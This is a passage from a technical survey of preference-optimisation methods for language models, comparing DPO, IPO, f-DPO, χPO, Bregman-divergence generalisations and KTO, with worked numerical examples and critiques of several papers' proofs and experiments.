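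A second experiment is meant to show that DPO eliminates any response that never wins. But the dataset as printed contains only two comparisons, one won by a and one by b, so neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss depends on c. If the dataset also included a comparison in which a beats c, DPO would push the probability of c to zero, while IPO at τ = 1 would leave it at 23%.

### Smoothed labels and limited training

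DPO's defenders can reply that simpler remedies, such as label smoothing, also prevent the divergence. Label smoothing treats each recorded winner as the better response with probability 1 − ε instead of 1. DPO's target gap for a pair is then log((1 − ε)/ε)/τ, which is finite and shrinks as τ grows. With ε = 0.1 and two responses that start out equally likely, the winner's probability becomes 0.90 at τ = 1 and 0.55 at τ = 10.

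Smoothing makes DPO much like IPO, since both then have a fixed target for every labelled pair. At the same τ, the targets are equal when ε = 0.38, so IPO's target for a certain win in this example is the same as DPO's for a 62% win. A drawback of smoothing is that a single ε assumes the same amount of noise in every pair, including those on which all judges would agree.

The other remedy is to stop training early, which Azar and colleagues acknowledge as a standard way to limit overfitting. The DPO gradient shrinks as the implicit reward gap between the two responses grows, so the gap diverges slowly. For one pair, under plain gradient descent and with the norm of the gap's own gradient held constant, reaching a gap of 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as reaching a gap of 5. A network trained for one or two passes over its data will therefore stay far from the limit. However, the stopping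 point then determines how far the policy moves, and β no longer has the meaning that the derivation gave it.

### The choice of rivals

IPO replaces the Bradley–Terry assumption with a dependence on μ, the distribution of competing responses. The reward p(y beats μ) changes with μ, so IPO has no defined optimum until μ is specified. The loss also assumes that both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution. This assumption fails when a strong model writes the winners and a weak one the losers, or when some pairs are left out. If the three-response experiment had omitted the comparison of a with c, the gap between them at τ = 1 would have been 1 instead of 0.67.

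Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse IPO with a tabular policy and unlimited data. They first show that, for any fixed μ with full support, one can construct preferences for which IPO does not favour the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other more than half the time.

Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. With uniform rivals, the average win probabilities are 0.57 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.32 for C. At τ = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, IPO gives B a probability of 0.60 and A 0.37, because B beats C so often. If 80% of rivals are A and 10% each are B and C, the averages become 0.52, 0.47 and 0.38, and A gets the highest probability, 0.55.

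Chen and colleagues prove that whenever a Condorcet winner exists, some choice of μ makes IPO rank it first. If μ almost always samples the winner as the competing response, the winner scores about ½ and every other response scores less. Choosing such a μ seems to require knowing the winner in advance, but they point out that good models already produce better responses more often. However, for some preferences with a consistent order, no choice of μ makes IPO reproduce the full ranking.

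These reversals cannot happen if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property, but the sampling distribution μ can still change how strongly IPO favours one response over another. For example, two responses with rewards of 1 and 0 win 99.8% and 99.3% of the time against a poor rival with a reward of −5, but 50% and 27% of the time against a rival with a reward of 1. Moving μ from poor rivals to good ones therefore makes IPO favour the better response much more strongly.

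DPO's optimum, by contrast, does not depend on μ if the Bradley–Terry model holds, as the derivation of DPO implies. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only case in which it doesn't. (With a restricted policy class, the mix of comparisons matters even under Bradley–Terry.) If θ_i is DPO's implicit reward for response i, the optimum satisfies

Σ_j μ_j σ(θ_i − θ_j) = p(i beats μ).

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of θ_i for every response. DPO's implicit rewards therefore rank responses by average win probability, as IPO's do, and the reversal between A and B above also applies to DPO. The two methods differ in how far apart they place the responses.

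This result casts doubt on the last experiment by Azar and colleagues. They used four responses. The first was preferred to each of the others 75% of the time. The second was preferred to one response 99% of the time, but to each of the other two only 25% of the time. They report that at τ = 0.1 IPO favoured the first response and DPO the second. With uniformly sampled pairs, the two responses' average win probabilities are 0.69 and 0.50, so the exact optimum of either loss favours the first. The reported difference must come from something else, such as uneven sampling or incomplete training.

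Chen and colleagues also state that, for any preferences, moving the sampling towards uniform shrinks a weighted average of DPO's gaps. This cannot be true under the Bradley–Terry model, because they prove that sampling has no effect there.

### Repeated training

Developers often repeat preference training, using the latest model to write new responses and sometimes to replace the reference policy. Chen and colleagues model this with two parameters, λ and α. A fraction λ of the responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The next round's reference policy is proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α), so α = 0 keeps the original reference and α = 1 replaces it with the current policy.

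If repeated rounds of IPO converge, the final log-ratio gaps are the differences in average win probability divided by τ(1 − α). Setting α = 0.9 therefore has the same effect on the final gaps as dividing τ by ten. At α = 1 the gaps grow in every round, so IPO's bounded reward limits how far the policy moves in one round but not over many. In the example with two responses, one of which is always preferred, each round at τ = 1 adds 0.5 to the gap. After ten rounds the preferred response has a probability of 0.99, the same as after one round at τ = 0.1.

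For strongly transitive preferences with a strict order, Chen and colleagues prove that α = 1 drives the probability of the best response to one. Cycles have a different effect. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + a, and the original reference policy is uniform. The uniform policy is then a fixed point of repeated IPO, but it is unstable if

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

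From any other nearby policy, the model keeps shifting between the three responses. With a fixed reference policy, training only on the model's own responses and τ = 0.1, this happens when each win probability exceeds about 67%. The corresponding condition for DPO has 16a² in place of a², so a cycle in which each response beats the next 55% of the time is enough. Lowering α or λ, or raising τ, can restore convergence.

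To see whether realistic preferences behave this way, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates responses on several qualities. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they picked a quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a win probability. This gave 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 that were strongly transitive. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, larger values of α and λ/τ produced stronger oscillations on average in the sets with cycles and near-deterministic policies in the strongly transitive sets. The simulations applied the formula for the optimal policy and did not train a language model. Picking a new quality for each pair creates cycles that a single consistent judge might not show.

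### Judging methods by win rate

If preferences need not come from a reward, average reward is no longer an obvious measure of success. Zhang and Ranganath argue that the only measure justified by preference data alone is a form of win rate. They require that, for a fixed prompt, model response and rival response, the score be an increasing function of the probability that the model's response is preferred. When any of these varies, the score must be the average over the cases, weighted by how often each occurs.

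The only objectives that meet the requirements have the form E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] for some increasing Ψ, which is the first term of the ΨPO objective. The proof is short because an average is determined by its values in the individual cases. Most of the argument therefore rests on the second requirement, which rules out rewarding a model for varied responses. The result does not determine Ψ or the rival. Without a KL penalty, the best policy is the same for every choice of these if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but can differ if it does not. In the example with A, B and C, the policy with the highest win rate against uniform rivals always answers B, while the one with the highest win rate against A always answers A.

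DPO passes one of the two tests that Zhang and Ranganath derive from this standard. Its optimum under the Bradley–Terry model maximises a form of win rate, with log-odds as Ψ, among policies equally close to the reference. DPO fails the other test because a lower DPO loss need not mean a better policy. The loss weights pairs by their frequency in the dataset, not by how often the model would write them. Fresh samples from the model would not fully solve this, because the loss measures how well the policy predicts labels, which does not depend on the win probability alone. The same objections apply to the IPO loss, even though the objective behind it is a regularised win rate. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of validation loss.

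Fine-tuning on winners alone fails both tests. The fine-tuned model's best possible win rate against the original model is ½ plus twice the variance of the responses' average win probabilities. If there are two equally likely responses and one is always preferred to the other, this maximum is 0.625.

In the same example, DPO always gives the better response and achieves the maximum win rate of 0.75, while IPO at τ = 1 achieves 0.56. Judged by win rate, DPO's behaviour is a fault only if the preference is less certain than the labels suggest, or if staying close to the reference policy matters for some other reason.

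Zhang and Ranganath also compared choices of Ψ, using PPO and two datasets. They tried four values of β and three sources of preference probabilities: the judge model that also scored the results, a learned model that compares pairs, and a Bradley–Terry reward model. No Ψ was best in every setting, and how well training lowered the loss predicted the final win rate better than the choice of Ψ did. But the identity beat the log-odds in 12 of the 16 settings where a model compared pairs directly, and in only 2 of the 8 that used a Bradley–Terry reward model. Some of these differences were tiny, but the pattern fits the concern about unbounded log-odds, since a model that compares pairs can output probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

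## Replacing the KL penalty or the logistic loss

DPO takes from RLHF both the KL penalty, which determines the form of the implicit reward, and the logistic loss, which compares the implicit rewards of two responses. Several researchers have tried other penalties or more general losses. DPO is practical because an unknown constant cancels in the difference between the two responses' rewards, and most of these variants keep that property.

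### f-divergences

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. Let u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so that u = 1 for a response whose probability has not changed. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0 that is strictly convex around 1, the divergence is

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y|x) f(u), where the sum runs over all responses.

Choosing f(u) = u log u gives KL(π‖π_ref), the usual RLHF penalty, known in this literature as reverse KL, while f(u) = −log u gives KL(π_ref‖π), or forward KL. Forward KL favours varied output because it becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to a response that the reference policy sometimes gives, whereas reverse KL can stay finite. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is always finite, measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two.

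| Penalty | f(u) | Slope f′(u) | f′(u) as u falls to 0 | u f″(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | −∞ | 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −∞ | 1/u |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | 1/(1 + u) |
| Chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² | u − 1 | −1 | u |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | ½(u − 1)² + u log u | u + log u | −∞ | 1 + u |

The last column shows how much f′(u) changes when the log-ratio log u rises by a small amount, per unit of the rise. (Some losses use f-divergences for another purpose, to measure the distance between good and bad responses.)

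### f-DPO

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, repeat DPO's derivation with the penalty β D_f. At the optimum, every response satisfies

r(y) = β f′(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ − α(y).

The multiplier λ makes the probabilities add to one and is the same for every response. The multiplier α(y) stops π*(y) from becoming negative. It is zero whenever π*(y) is positive. If all the α(y) are zero, the reward is β f′(π*/π_ref) plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting loss, f-DPO, is

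−log σ(β f′(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β f′(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The proof requires three conditions. The reference policy must give every response a positive probability, or the ratio is undefined. The slope f′ must be invertible, so that each reward corresponds to a single ratio. Total variation does not meet this condition because its slope takes only two values, −½ and ½. Finally, zero must lie outside the domain of f′, which for these functions means that the slope falls to −∞ as u approaches zero. Raising a response's probability from zero then reduces the penalty at an unbounded rate, so the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability, and every α(y) is zero.

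In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a reference policy of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β = 1, reverse KL gives the optimal policy (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) and forward KL gives (0.21, 0.22, 0.57). The Jensen–Shannon penalty is half as strong as either KL penalty for small changes from the reference policy. Doubling β to 2 compensates for this and gives (0.19, 0.24, 0.57).

Wang and colleagues first write the optimum as π_ref times the inverse of f′ at r/β, divided by a normalising constant. This cannot be right in general, because adding the same number to every reward would then change the policy, though it should not. Their later formula, with λ inside the inverse function, is correct.

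The choice of f also affects how training separates two responses. Under forward KL, the implicit reward is −β/u, which starts at −β and stays below zero. With β = 0.1, making the winner more likely adds less than 0.1 to its reward. To produce a reward gap of 2, training must therefore cut the loser's probability at least 20-fold. Jensen–Shannon also caps the implicit reward, at β log 2, whereas DPO's has no upper limit.

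This may partly explain the results of Wang and colleagues, who trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. Accuracy, presumably at ranking pairs, was 67.2% with reverse KL, 66.8% with Jensen–Shannon and 54.3% with forward KL. Diversity, measured by a score for distinct two-word sequences, was 0.151 with reverse KL, 0.159 with Jensen–Shannon and 0.210 with forward KL. Jensen–Shannon therefore gave slightly more diversity than reverse KL with almost no loss of accuracy.

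Wang and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning can increase a model's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, by at most 2√(2 KL) for a given prompt. Calibration error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when the KL divergence is below 0.125 nats.

### Why chi-squared needs a KL term

The chi-squared penalty grows with the square of the ratio of policy to reference probability, so it penalises large increases in probability much more than KL does. But its slope at zero is finite (−1), so the optimal policy can give a response zero probability.

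With β = 0.5 in the same example, the best policy under the chi-squared penalty is (0, 0.36, 0.64). The implicit rewards β(u − 1) are −0.5, 0.1 and 1.1. The gap of 1 between C and B is correct, but the gap between B and A is only 0.6. Lowering A's true reward from 0 to −10 would leave the policy unchanged, so the policy does not determine A's reward.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) solve this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* by adding reverse KL to the chi-squared penalty. The slope becomes u + log u, which falls to −∞ as u approaches zero. Their method, χPO, therefore replaces log u in the DPO loss with u + log u. It also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards. The KL term only keeps probabilities positive, and the theoretical guarantee is the same for any smaller positive weight on it.

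For small u the logarithm dominates, so χPO can reduce a response's probability about as far as DPO can. For large u the linear term dominates. Ignoring normalisation, a scaled reward r/β of 10 multiplies a response's probability by e^10, or about 22,000, under the KL penalty. Under χPO the multiplier solves u + log u = 10 and is about 8. In the example with β = 0.5, χPO's optimum is (0.17, 0.34, 0.48), compared with (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) for DPO.

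### The coverage guarantee

Huang and colleagues chose chi-squared because it measures how far one can trust a reward model on new responses. Define the coverage coefficient of a policy as

C^π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

which equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. Suppose the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on responses from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on responses from π is at most ε√C^π. The chi-squared penalty on π is β(C^π − 1)/2, which grows faster than the possible error. A policy that exploits errors in the reward can therefore gain only about ε²/(2β) after paying the penalty, however far it moves.

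This leads to a guarantee that DPO lacks. If β suits the comparison policy π, the expected reward of χPO's policy falls short of π's by at most a quantity of order

e^(2R) √(C^π/n),

where n is the number of comparisons and R is the range of the true reward. (The full bound also has factors for the range of the implicit rewards and the size of the policy class.) Only the policy one hopes to match needs good coverage. Song and colleagues showed that DPO needs coverage of every policy.

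The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, responses sampled from the reference policy, bounded implicit rewards and a policy class that contains the optimum. It also assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss. The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 when R = 5, so the bound shows how the error scales but is too loose to give a useful guarantee for a real training run.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. In one version, the reference policy gives a safe response a probability of 0.5, two rare responses 0.005 each and a poor response 0.49. The true rewards are 0.5 for the safe response, 1 for the first rare response and 0 for the others. Another candidate reward function swaps the rewards of the two rare responses. A dataset of 100 comparisons has a 13% chance of containing neither rare response, and fitting may then produce the wrong function.

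If it does, DPO with β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare response a probability of 60%. Its expected reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26. With the same β and the same mistaken reward, χPO gives the safe response a probability of 93% and has an expected reward of 0.47. More regularisation helps DPO, but its expected reward peaks at 0.42, when β is about 0.22. A more elaborate construction in the paper shows that no choice of β gives DPO a comparable guarantee, and neither does adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss.

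The guarantee does not extend to preferences without an underlying reward. In that setting, Huang and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They prove that good coverage of such a policy is not enough for any algorithm to find it, however large the dataset, because the algorithm also needs information about the other policies.

### Experiments with χPO

Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows its win rates against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

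| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is much less sensitive to weak regularisation and long training. But equal values of β do not mean equal regularisation, since χPO adds a second penalty. At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is well within the margin of error, so the experiment supports χPO as a safeguard against poor settings more than as an improvement on well-tuned DPO.

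Even that result needs confirmation. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) used the same dataset and family of models but report that they could not reproduce the chi-squared results. They give no details of the attempt, so the problem could be the method or the implementation. They also failed to reproduce DPO baselines on Anthropic's dialogue dataset.

### Other penalties in online RLHF

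When new labels are collected in every round, poor coverage matters less, and theorists can study how quickly a policy can improve under each penalty. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse this setting for every f that meets the conditions for f-DPO, assuming that the true reward belongs to a known, finite class of functions.

The first algorithm raises the estimated reward of uncertain responses. Its regret, the total shortfall from the best achievable objective, grows logarithmically with the number of rounds T, apart from a factor for the complexity of the reward class. The second algorithm needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty. It draws up to half of its pairs from a distribution proportional to π_ref/f″(u), which is large where a small error in the reward would change the policy most. For reverse KL, this distribution is the current policy. In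 the remaining pairs, one response comes from a version of this distribution tilted towards high estimated rewards, and the other from a version tilted towards low ones. The second algorithm's shortfall after T rounds is of order 1/T.

The first bound depends on f through a constant, the largest value of 1/(u f″(u)). This constant is the largest change in a response's log-probability per unit change in its scaled reward. It is 1 for reverse KL, below 1 for chi-squared plus KL, and at least 1 for forward KL, where it equals the largest ratio u. Penalties that make the policy less sensitive to reward errors therefore have tighter bounds.

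In simulations with ten possible responses and linear rewards, chi-squared plus KL also produced a smaller shortfall than KL alone. However, Wu and colleagues measure each shortfall against the best value of that penalty's own objective. A strong penalty keeps even the best policy close to the reference, which makes the target easier to reach. A smaller shortfall therefore does not necessarily mean better responses.

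*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) shows that earlier methods meant to encourage exploration can fail to do so. These methods add a bonus that favours reward functions under which the best policy would score highly. Expressed in terms of the policy, this bonus is a constant under reverse KL, so it has no effect. Under forward KL, it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from the reference policy. That average is highest when π = π_ref, so the bonus discourages exploration. The paper derives these results from the formula with the misplaced normalising constant, but the correct formula gives the same bonuses if λ is held fixed.

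### Proper losses and Bregman divergences

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generalises the penalty, the preference model and the loss together. It starts from proper losses, whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states an event's true probability. Log loss and squared error are proper, but absolute error is not. If an event has probability 0.7 and the forecaster states q, the expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which is lowest at q = 1 rather than q = 0.7.

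The extra loss from stating q instead of p is always a Bregman divergence. For a convex function φ, this is

D_φ(p‖q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − ∇φ(q)·(p − q),

the height of φ at p above its tangent at q. For log loss the extra loss is KL(p‖q), and for squared error it is the squared distance between p and q. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.5 in a yes-or-no forecast, the two values are 0.08 and 0.04. (Bregman divergences also appear in work that treats DPO as estimating a ratio of probabilities.)

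Zhou and colleagues replace RLHF's KL penalty with a Bregman divergence. They argue that, after one round of training, the new policy should be the best starting point for the next round whatever the reward, and they express this as a requirement that the penalty come from a proper loss. The implicit reward becomes

∂φ/∂π(y) at π_θ, minus the same derivative at π_ref, plus a constant,

and the constant cancels as before. If the optimal policy gives a response zero probability, Zhou and colleagues add the multiplier α(y) to its reward. The cancellation then survives, but the quantity that judges must be comparing is no longer the original reward.

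Some penalties that satisfy the theory would be useless for language models. For example, squared distance gives an implicit reward of 2(π_θ − π_ref). Long responses have such small probabilities that their implicit rewards would be practically zero and would provide almost no training signal.

### A choice model with abstention

In the Bradley–Terry model, a judge always picks one of the two responses. Zhou and colleagues want to allow judges to decline to choose. They adapt an older theory of choice by adding lotteries, in which chance decides which of two responses the judge sees, and extending the theory's axioms to cover them.

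- The probability of choosing a lottery is the weighted average of the probabilities for the responses in it.
- A judge never abstains between two copies of the same option, a property they call bearability.
- If a judge never abstains between A and B or between A and C, and prefers A to both or both to A, the judge never abstains between B and C. For example, someone who would rather visit a zoo or a maze than a library should be able to choose between the zoo and the maze.
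- If a judge prefers A to B, a chain of options connects them, with no abstention and a preference for the earlier option at each step. Two possible conference speakers may be hard to compare directly, but a series of intermediate candidates could link them.
- Strengths of preference add up consistently. If A beats B at least as strongly as D beats E, and B beats C at least as strongly as E beats F, then A beats C at least as strongly as D beats F.

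From these axioms they derive a utility u(y) for each response and a strictly increasing function F such that y_1 beats y_2 with probability F(u(y_1) − u(y_2)). They require only that F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1, and any shortfall from 1 is the probability of abstaining.

As stated, however, the axioms rule out abstention. Suppose a judge who compares A with B picks each 40% of the time and abstains 20% of the time. If the judge compares two copies of a lottery that gives A or B with equal probability, the copies produce different responses half the time, so the judge abstains in 10% of cases, which violates bearability. The same argument applies to any pair on which a judge sometimes abstains, and the result also follows from a lemma in the paper's appendix. Requiring bearability only for single responses would remove this contradiction, but the proof would need checking again.

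### Any loss with any choice model

The main theorem in *DPO Unchained* does not depend on abstention. For any strictly increasing loss function ψ and any strictly increasing choice function F, Zhou and colleagues construct a strictly proper loss that connects the two. Developers could then choose the implicit reward and the loss without committing to a particular model of human choice.

A proper loss for yes-or-no forecasts has two parts, ℓ_1(q) for when the event happens and ℓ_0(q) for when it does not. Zhou and colleagues set ℓ_0(q) = ψ(F⁻¹(q)) and choose ℓ_1 so that

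ℓ_1′(q) = −((1 − q)/q) ℓ_0′(q).

If the event has probability p, the slope of the expected loss is ℓ_0′(q)(q − p)/q, which changes sign only at q = p. The argument requires ℓ_0 to be increasing, but ℓ_0 can be nonconvex. The framework also allows SimPO's length normalisation and any nonnegative target margin.

The theorem says less about training than it seems to. Let Δ be the implicit reward gap between y_1 and y_2. Training incurs a loss of ψ(−Δ) when y_1 wins and ψ(Δ) when y_2 wins, so the expected loss is

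p ψ(−Δ) + (1 − p) ψ(Δ).

Neither F nor ℓ_1 appears in this expression, so the best Δ is the same whichever choice model the judges follow, and it need not equal the difference in utility between the two responses. Suppose judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 2, so that y_1 wins 88% of the time. The logistic loss recovers the gap of 2, but the exponential loss ψ(z) = e^z has its minimum at Δ = 1. Changing β could compensate in this case, but for other combinations of F and ψ no single rescaling would work. The theorem's guarantee that training recovers the utilities holds only when the two parts of the loss mirror each other, as they do in DPO.

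A nonconvex loss can lack a finite minimum even with unlimited data and noisy labels, so the policy would keep moving, whereas DPO's loss has this problem only with one-sided labels. In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues modified the exponential loss so that the loss for a wrongly ranked pair levels off at a value a. With a = 3, the expected loss has no finite minimum once a response wins more than 69% of its comparisons. The thresholds for a = 6 and a = 10 are 90% and 96%. They trained a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters on the modified loss and compared it on AlpacaEval 2 with one trained on the ordinary exponential loss. The model trained on the modified loss won 53.0% of comparisons at a = 3, 54.5% at a = 6 and 44.6% at a = 10, averaged over two runs. Most preference datasets label each pair only once, so the lack of a finite minimum may have little effect in such short runs.

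The theorem allows any increasing loss to be combined with any choice model in the framework, so the choice theory cannot help a developer decide between such losses. The theory does restrict preferences, ruling out cycles and the earlier case in which A beats both B and C 60% of the time while B beats C 95% of the time.

The framework also excludes several methods that have good arguments in their favour. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover f-DPO or χPO, although χPO has a coverage guarantee that DPO lacks. It excludes IPO because IPO's squared loss penalises overshooting the target gap and so is not increasing. That penalty restrains IPO when preferences are certain.

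## KTO: from prospect theory to divergence estimation

DPO, IPO and their relatives compare two responses to the same prompt, so any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single responses labelled good or bad, so these constants do not cancel. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived KTO from a theory of how people judge gains and losses rather than from the RLHF objective. Later papers interpret the same loss as an estimate of the divergence between the distributions of good and bad responses, which better explains what KTO learns.

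### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain why people turn down gambles that would make them richer on average. In their account, people judge an outcome z by comparing it with a reference point z_0, such as their current wealth. Its subjective value is

(z − z_0)^α for a gain, and −λ(z_0 − z)^α for a loss.

In their experiments, the median parameters were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these parameters, winning $100 is worth 57.5 and losing $100 is worth −129.5, so a bet with equal chances of each is worth −36, and most people would refuse it. The larger effect of losses is called loss aversion. Because α is below 1, sensitivity also diminishes away from the reference point, so winning $200 is worth 106, less than twice the value of winning $100.

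Prospect theory also describes how people misjudge probabilities, but Ethayarajh and colleagues leave this part out because someone who rates a chatbot's response does not see how likely the other possible responses were.

### The KTO loss

KTO replaces the sum of money in prospect theory with the log-ratio h(y) between the trained and reference policies. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the exponent α made training numerically unstable, so they replaced the power curve with the logistic function. With u = β(h(y) − z_0), the loss is λ_D(1 − σ(u)) for a response marked good and λ_U σ(u) for one marked bad.

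The logistic curve keeps the reference point and the diminishing sensitivity, since it is steepest at z_0 and flattens on both sides. A larger β makes it flatten closer to z_0.

Loss aversion mostly disappears in KTO because the logistic curve is symmetric and the weights λ_D and λ_U depend on a response's label, not on whether its log-ratio is above or below z_0. Both weights are 1 by default. If the data are unbalanced, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest reversing this for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

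The new curve, σ, is also bounded between 0 and 1, whereas the value of money in prospect theory has no upper limit. KTO's optimum and its connection to divergences both depend on this bound.

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family they call human-aware losses. A loss belongs if it equals a constant plus a weighted average of v(r − r_0), where v never decreases, r is proportional to the log-ratio, and r_0 is the average r over some set of comparison responses. DPO qualifies, with the losing response as the comparison, and so does PPO's clipped objective. The definition does not require loss aversion or an S-shaped curve, so membership is weak evidence that a loss reflects human psychology.

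The KTO paper compared two human-aware losses, DPO and an offline version of PPO, with two losses outside that family. The human-aware losses did at least as well as the others at every model size from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, but the difference was significant only from 13 billion upwards. Because the four methods differ in many ways, the comparison cannot show that the property shared by the human-aware losses was responsible. More surprisingly, offline PPO matched DPO on all but the largest model, although its only rewards were +1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones.

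### The reference point

In theory, z_0 is KL(π_θ‖π_ref), but KTO estimates it from mismatched prompts and responses in the training batch. It pairs the first prompt with the second response, the second with the third, and so on, then averages the log-ratios of these pairs. If the average is negative, KTO sets z_0 to zero. For example, log-ratios of 0.4, −0.9 and 0.2 average −0.1, so z_0 = 0.

The estimate is biased because the policy would almost never write these mismatched responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose mismatched responses because the matched ones are often deliberately good or bad examples with unusually large log-ratios. They also argue that a person's reference point would be biased too, towards whatever they had rated recently.

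Training treats z_0 as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. The stated reason is stability, but the formula suggests that this also avoids pushing the policy to increase its KL divergence when it trains on a bad response. Raising z_0 increases the loss on good responses but reduces it on bad ones, so a gradient through z_0 would have that effect.

As a result, z_0 only determines which examples have the most influence, and does not penalise divergence from the reference policy. The gradient for each response is proportional to σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is 0.25 at u = 0 and 0.007 at u = ±5. *Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Kawata, Oko and colleagues, 2025) includes KTO in a framework for image generators that adds a separate KL penalty outside the logistic function.

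Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, found signs that z_0 can destabilise training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic replies in Singlish, the English creole spoken in Singapore. During KTO training, the rewards oscillated and the KL divergence jumped, while rewards on unsafe examples declined. Supervised fine-tuning before KTO prevented the jump.

They suspect that z_0 flattens the loss in the wrong places. Suppose two good responses both have a log-ratio of 10, but z_0 is 5 for one and 10 for the other. With β = 1, the gradient factors are 0.007 and 0.25, so the response with the larger KL divergence gets the stronger push. (All responses in a batch share the same z_0, so this can happen only between batches.)

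The KTO-S variant replaces h − z_0 with h + z_0 whenever h is positive. As the KL divergence grows, the loss then gives a weaker push to good responses that have already become more likely. The change also makes the loss jump at h = 0, which the gradient does not reflect. The KL divergence fluctuated less with KTO-S, but the final results barely changed. The rate of toxic replies to unsafe prompts was 5.1% with KTO-S and 5.5% with KTO, compared with 50.5% before training. When fine-tuning came first, the rates were 8.5% with KTO-S and 8.7% with KTO, but KTO-S refused 4.1% of harmless prompts and KTO only 1.0%. These results come from one model and do not show that z_0 caused the instability.

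### What the loss optimises

Suppose judges mark a response good with probability q, and both weights are 1. For a fixed z_0, the expected loss on that response is

q(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − q)σ(u) = q + (1 − 2q)σ(u).

The loss is linear in σ(u), so it has no minimum at an intermediate value. It keeps falling as u rises if q is above ½, or as u drops if q is below ½. It therefore pushes a response with 60% approval in the same direction as one with 99% approval, but more weakly.

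A logarithmic loss behaves differently. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced one such method, BCO, whose simplest loss is −log σ(u) for good responses and −log(1 − σ(u)) for bad ones. The expected loss is lowest when σ(u) = q, so for q = 0.6 training would stop at the log-odds of q, u ≈ 0.41.

KTO's loss is the absolute error between the label (1 or 0) and the predicted probability σ(u), and absolute error is not a proper loss. *PIPA* (2025) proves an equivalent result for β = 1, that KTO maximises the expected probability of the correct label, whereas maximum likelihood maximises the expected logarithm of that probability. In this interpretation, the trained policy represents the distribution of good responses, the reference policy represents the distribution of bad ones, and z_0 is the prior log-odds that a response is bad.

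A real policy's probabilities must add to one, so it cannot raise the probability of every good response without limit. But moving probability from a response with q below ½ to one with q above ½ always lowers the expected loss. If any response has majority approval, the optimal tabular policy therefore gives zero probability to every response that most judges reject, for every β and every fixed z_0. Responses with majority approval can share the probability. For example, if two equally likely responses have approval rates of 90% and 60%, their optimal probabilities at β = 1 and z_0 = 0 are 83% and 17%.

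The RLHF optimum, by contrast, gives every response a positive probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues convert preference pairs into KTO data by marking each winner good and each loser bad. Consider again responses A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and suppose all three pairs are equally common. A is then marked good 19% of the time, B 50% and C 81%. KTO's optimum always answers C, whereas RLHF's optimum at β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

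This contradicts an assumption in *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024), which combines a preference loss with extra rewards for qualities such as readability. Its theory requires a preference loss whose optimum is the RLHF policy, and the paper lists KTO as one. DPO meets this requirement under the conditions given earlier, but KTO, which the paper's implementation is built on, does not.

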